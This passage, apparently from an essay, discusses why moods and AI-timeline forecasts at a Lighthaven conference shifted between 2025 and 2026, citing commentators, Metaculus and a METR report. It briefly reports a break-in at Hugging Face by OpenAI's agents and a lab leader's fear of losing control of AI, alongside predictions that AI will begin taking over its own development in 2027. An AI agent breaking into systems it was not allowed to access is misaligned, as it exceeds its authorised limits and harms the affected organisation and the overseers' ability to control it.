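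Recent events are also a simpler explanation for the change in mood between 2025 and 2026 than pressure from other guests. In 2025 Pariser found a general sense that recursive self-improvement was "still some time away". Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, attributes the new urgency to recent posts by AI companies and to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. (He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) One lab leader at the conference said the break-in had made him substantially more worried about losing control of AI. METR's report also gave grounds for urgency, but it came out a month later, so the guests could not have been reacting to it.

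The conference had the same host and venue in both years, but the mood around it moved in opposite directions. Mowshowitz noted in 2025 that many of the most aggressive timelines had grown longer that year. Local norms that pushed only toward early dates would not easily explain that change. Forecasters on Metaculus, few of whom were presumably at Lighthaven, also moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, so events probably explain the direction of the change. A weekend among frightened colleagues could still have moved some guests further than the news alone would have.

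Insiders also reacted differently to the METR report that followed. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI recalls that some prominent people in AI safety said the report made them feel physically ill. David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind were more skeptical of it.

Guests who told Pariser three to six months were predicting that AI would begin to take over its own development between January and April 2027. That prediction can be checked soon, but the panel had warned that the handover would be gradual and that "no one ever flips a switch". Unless the guests agree beforehand on what would count as the beginning, believers and skeptics could return to Lighthaven next autumn and disagree about whether the handover has begun.
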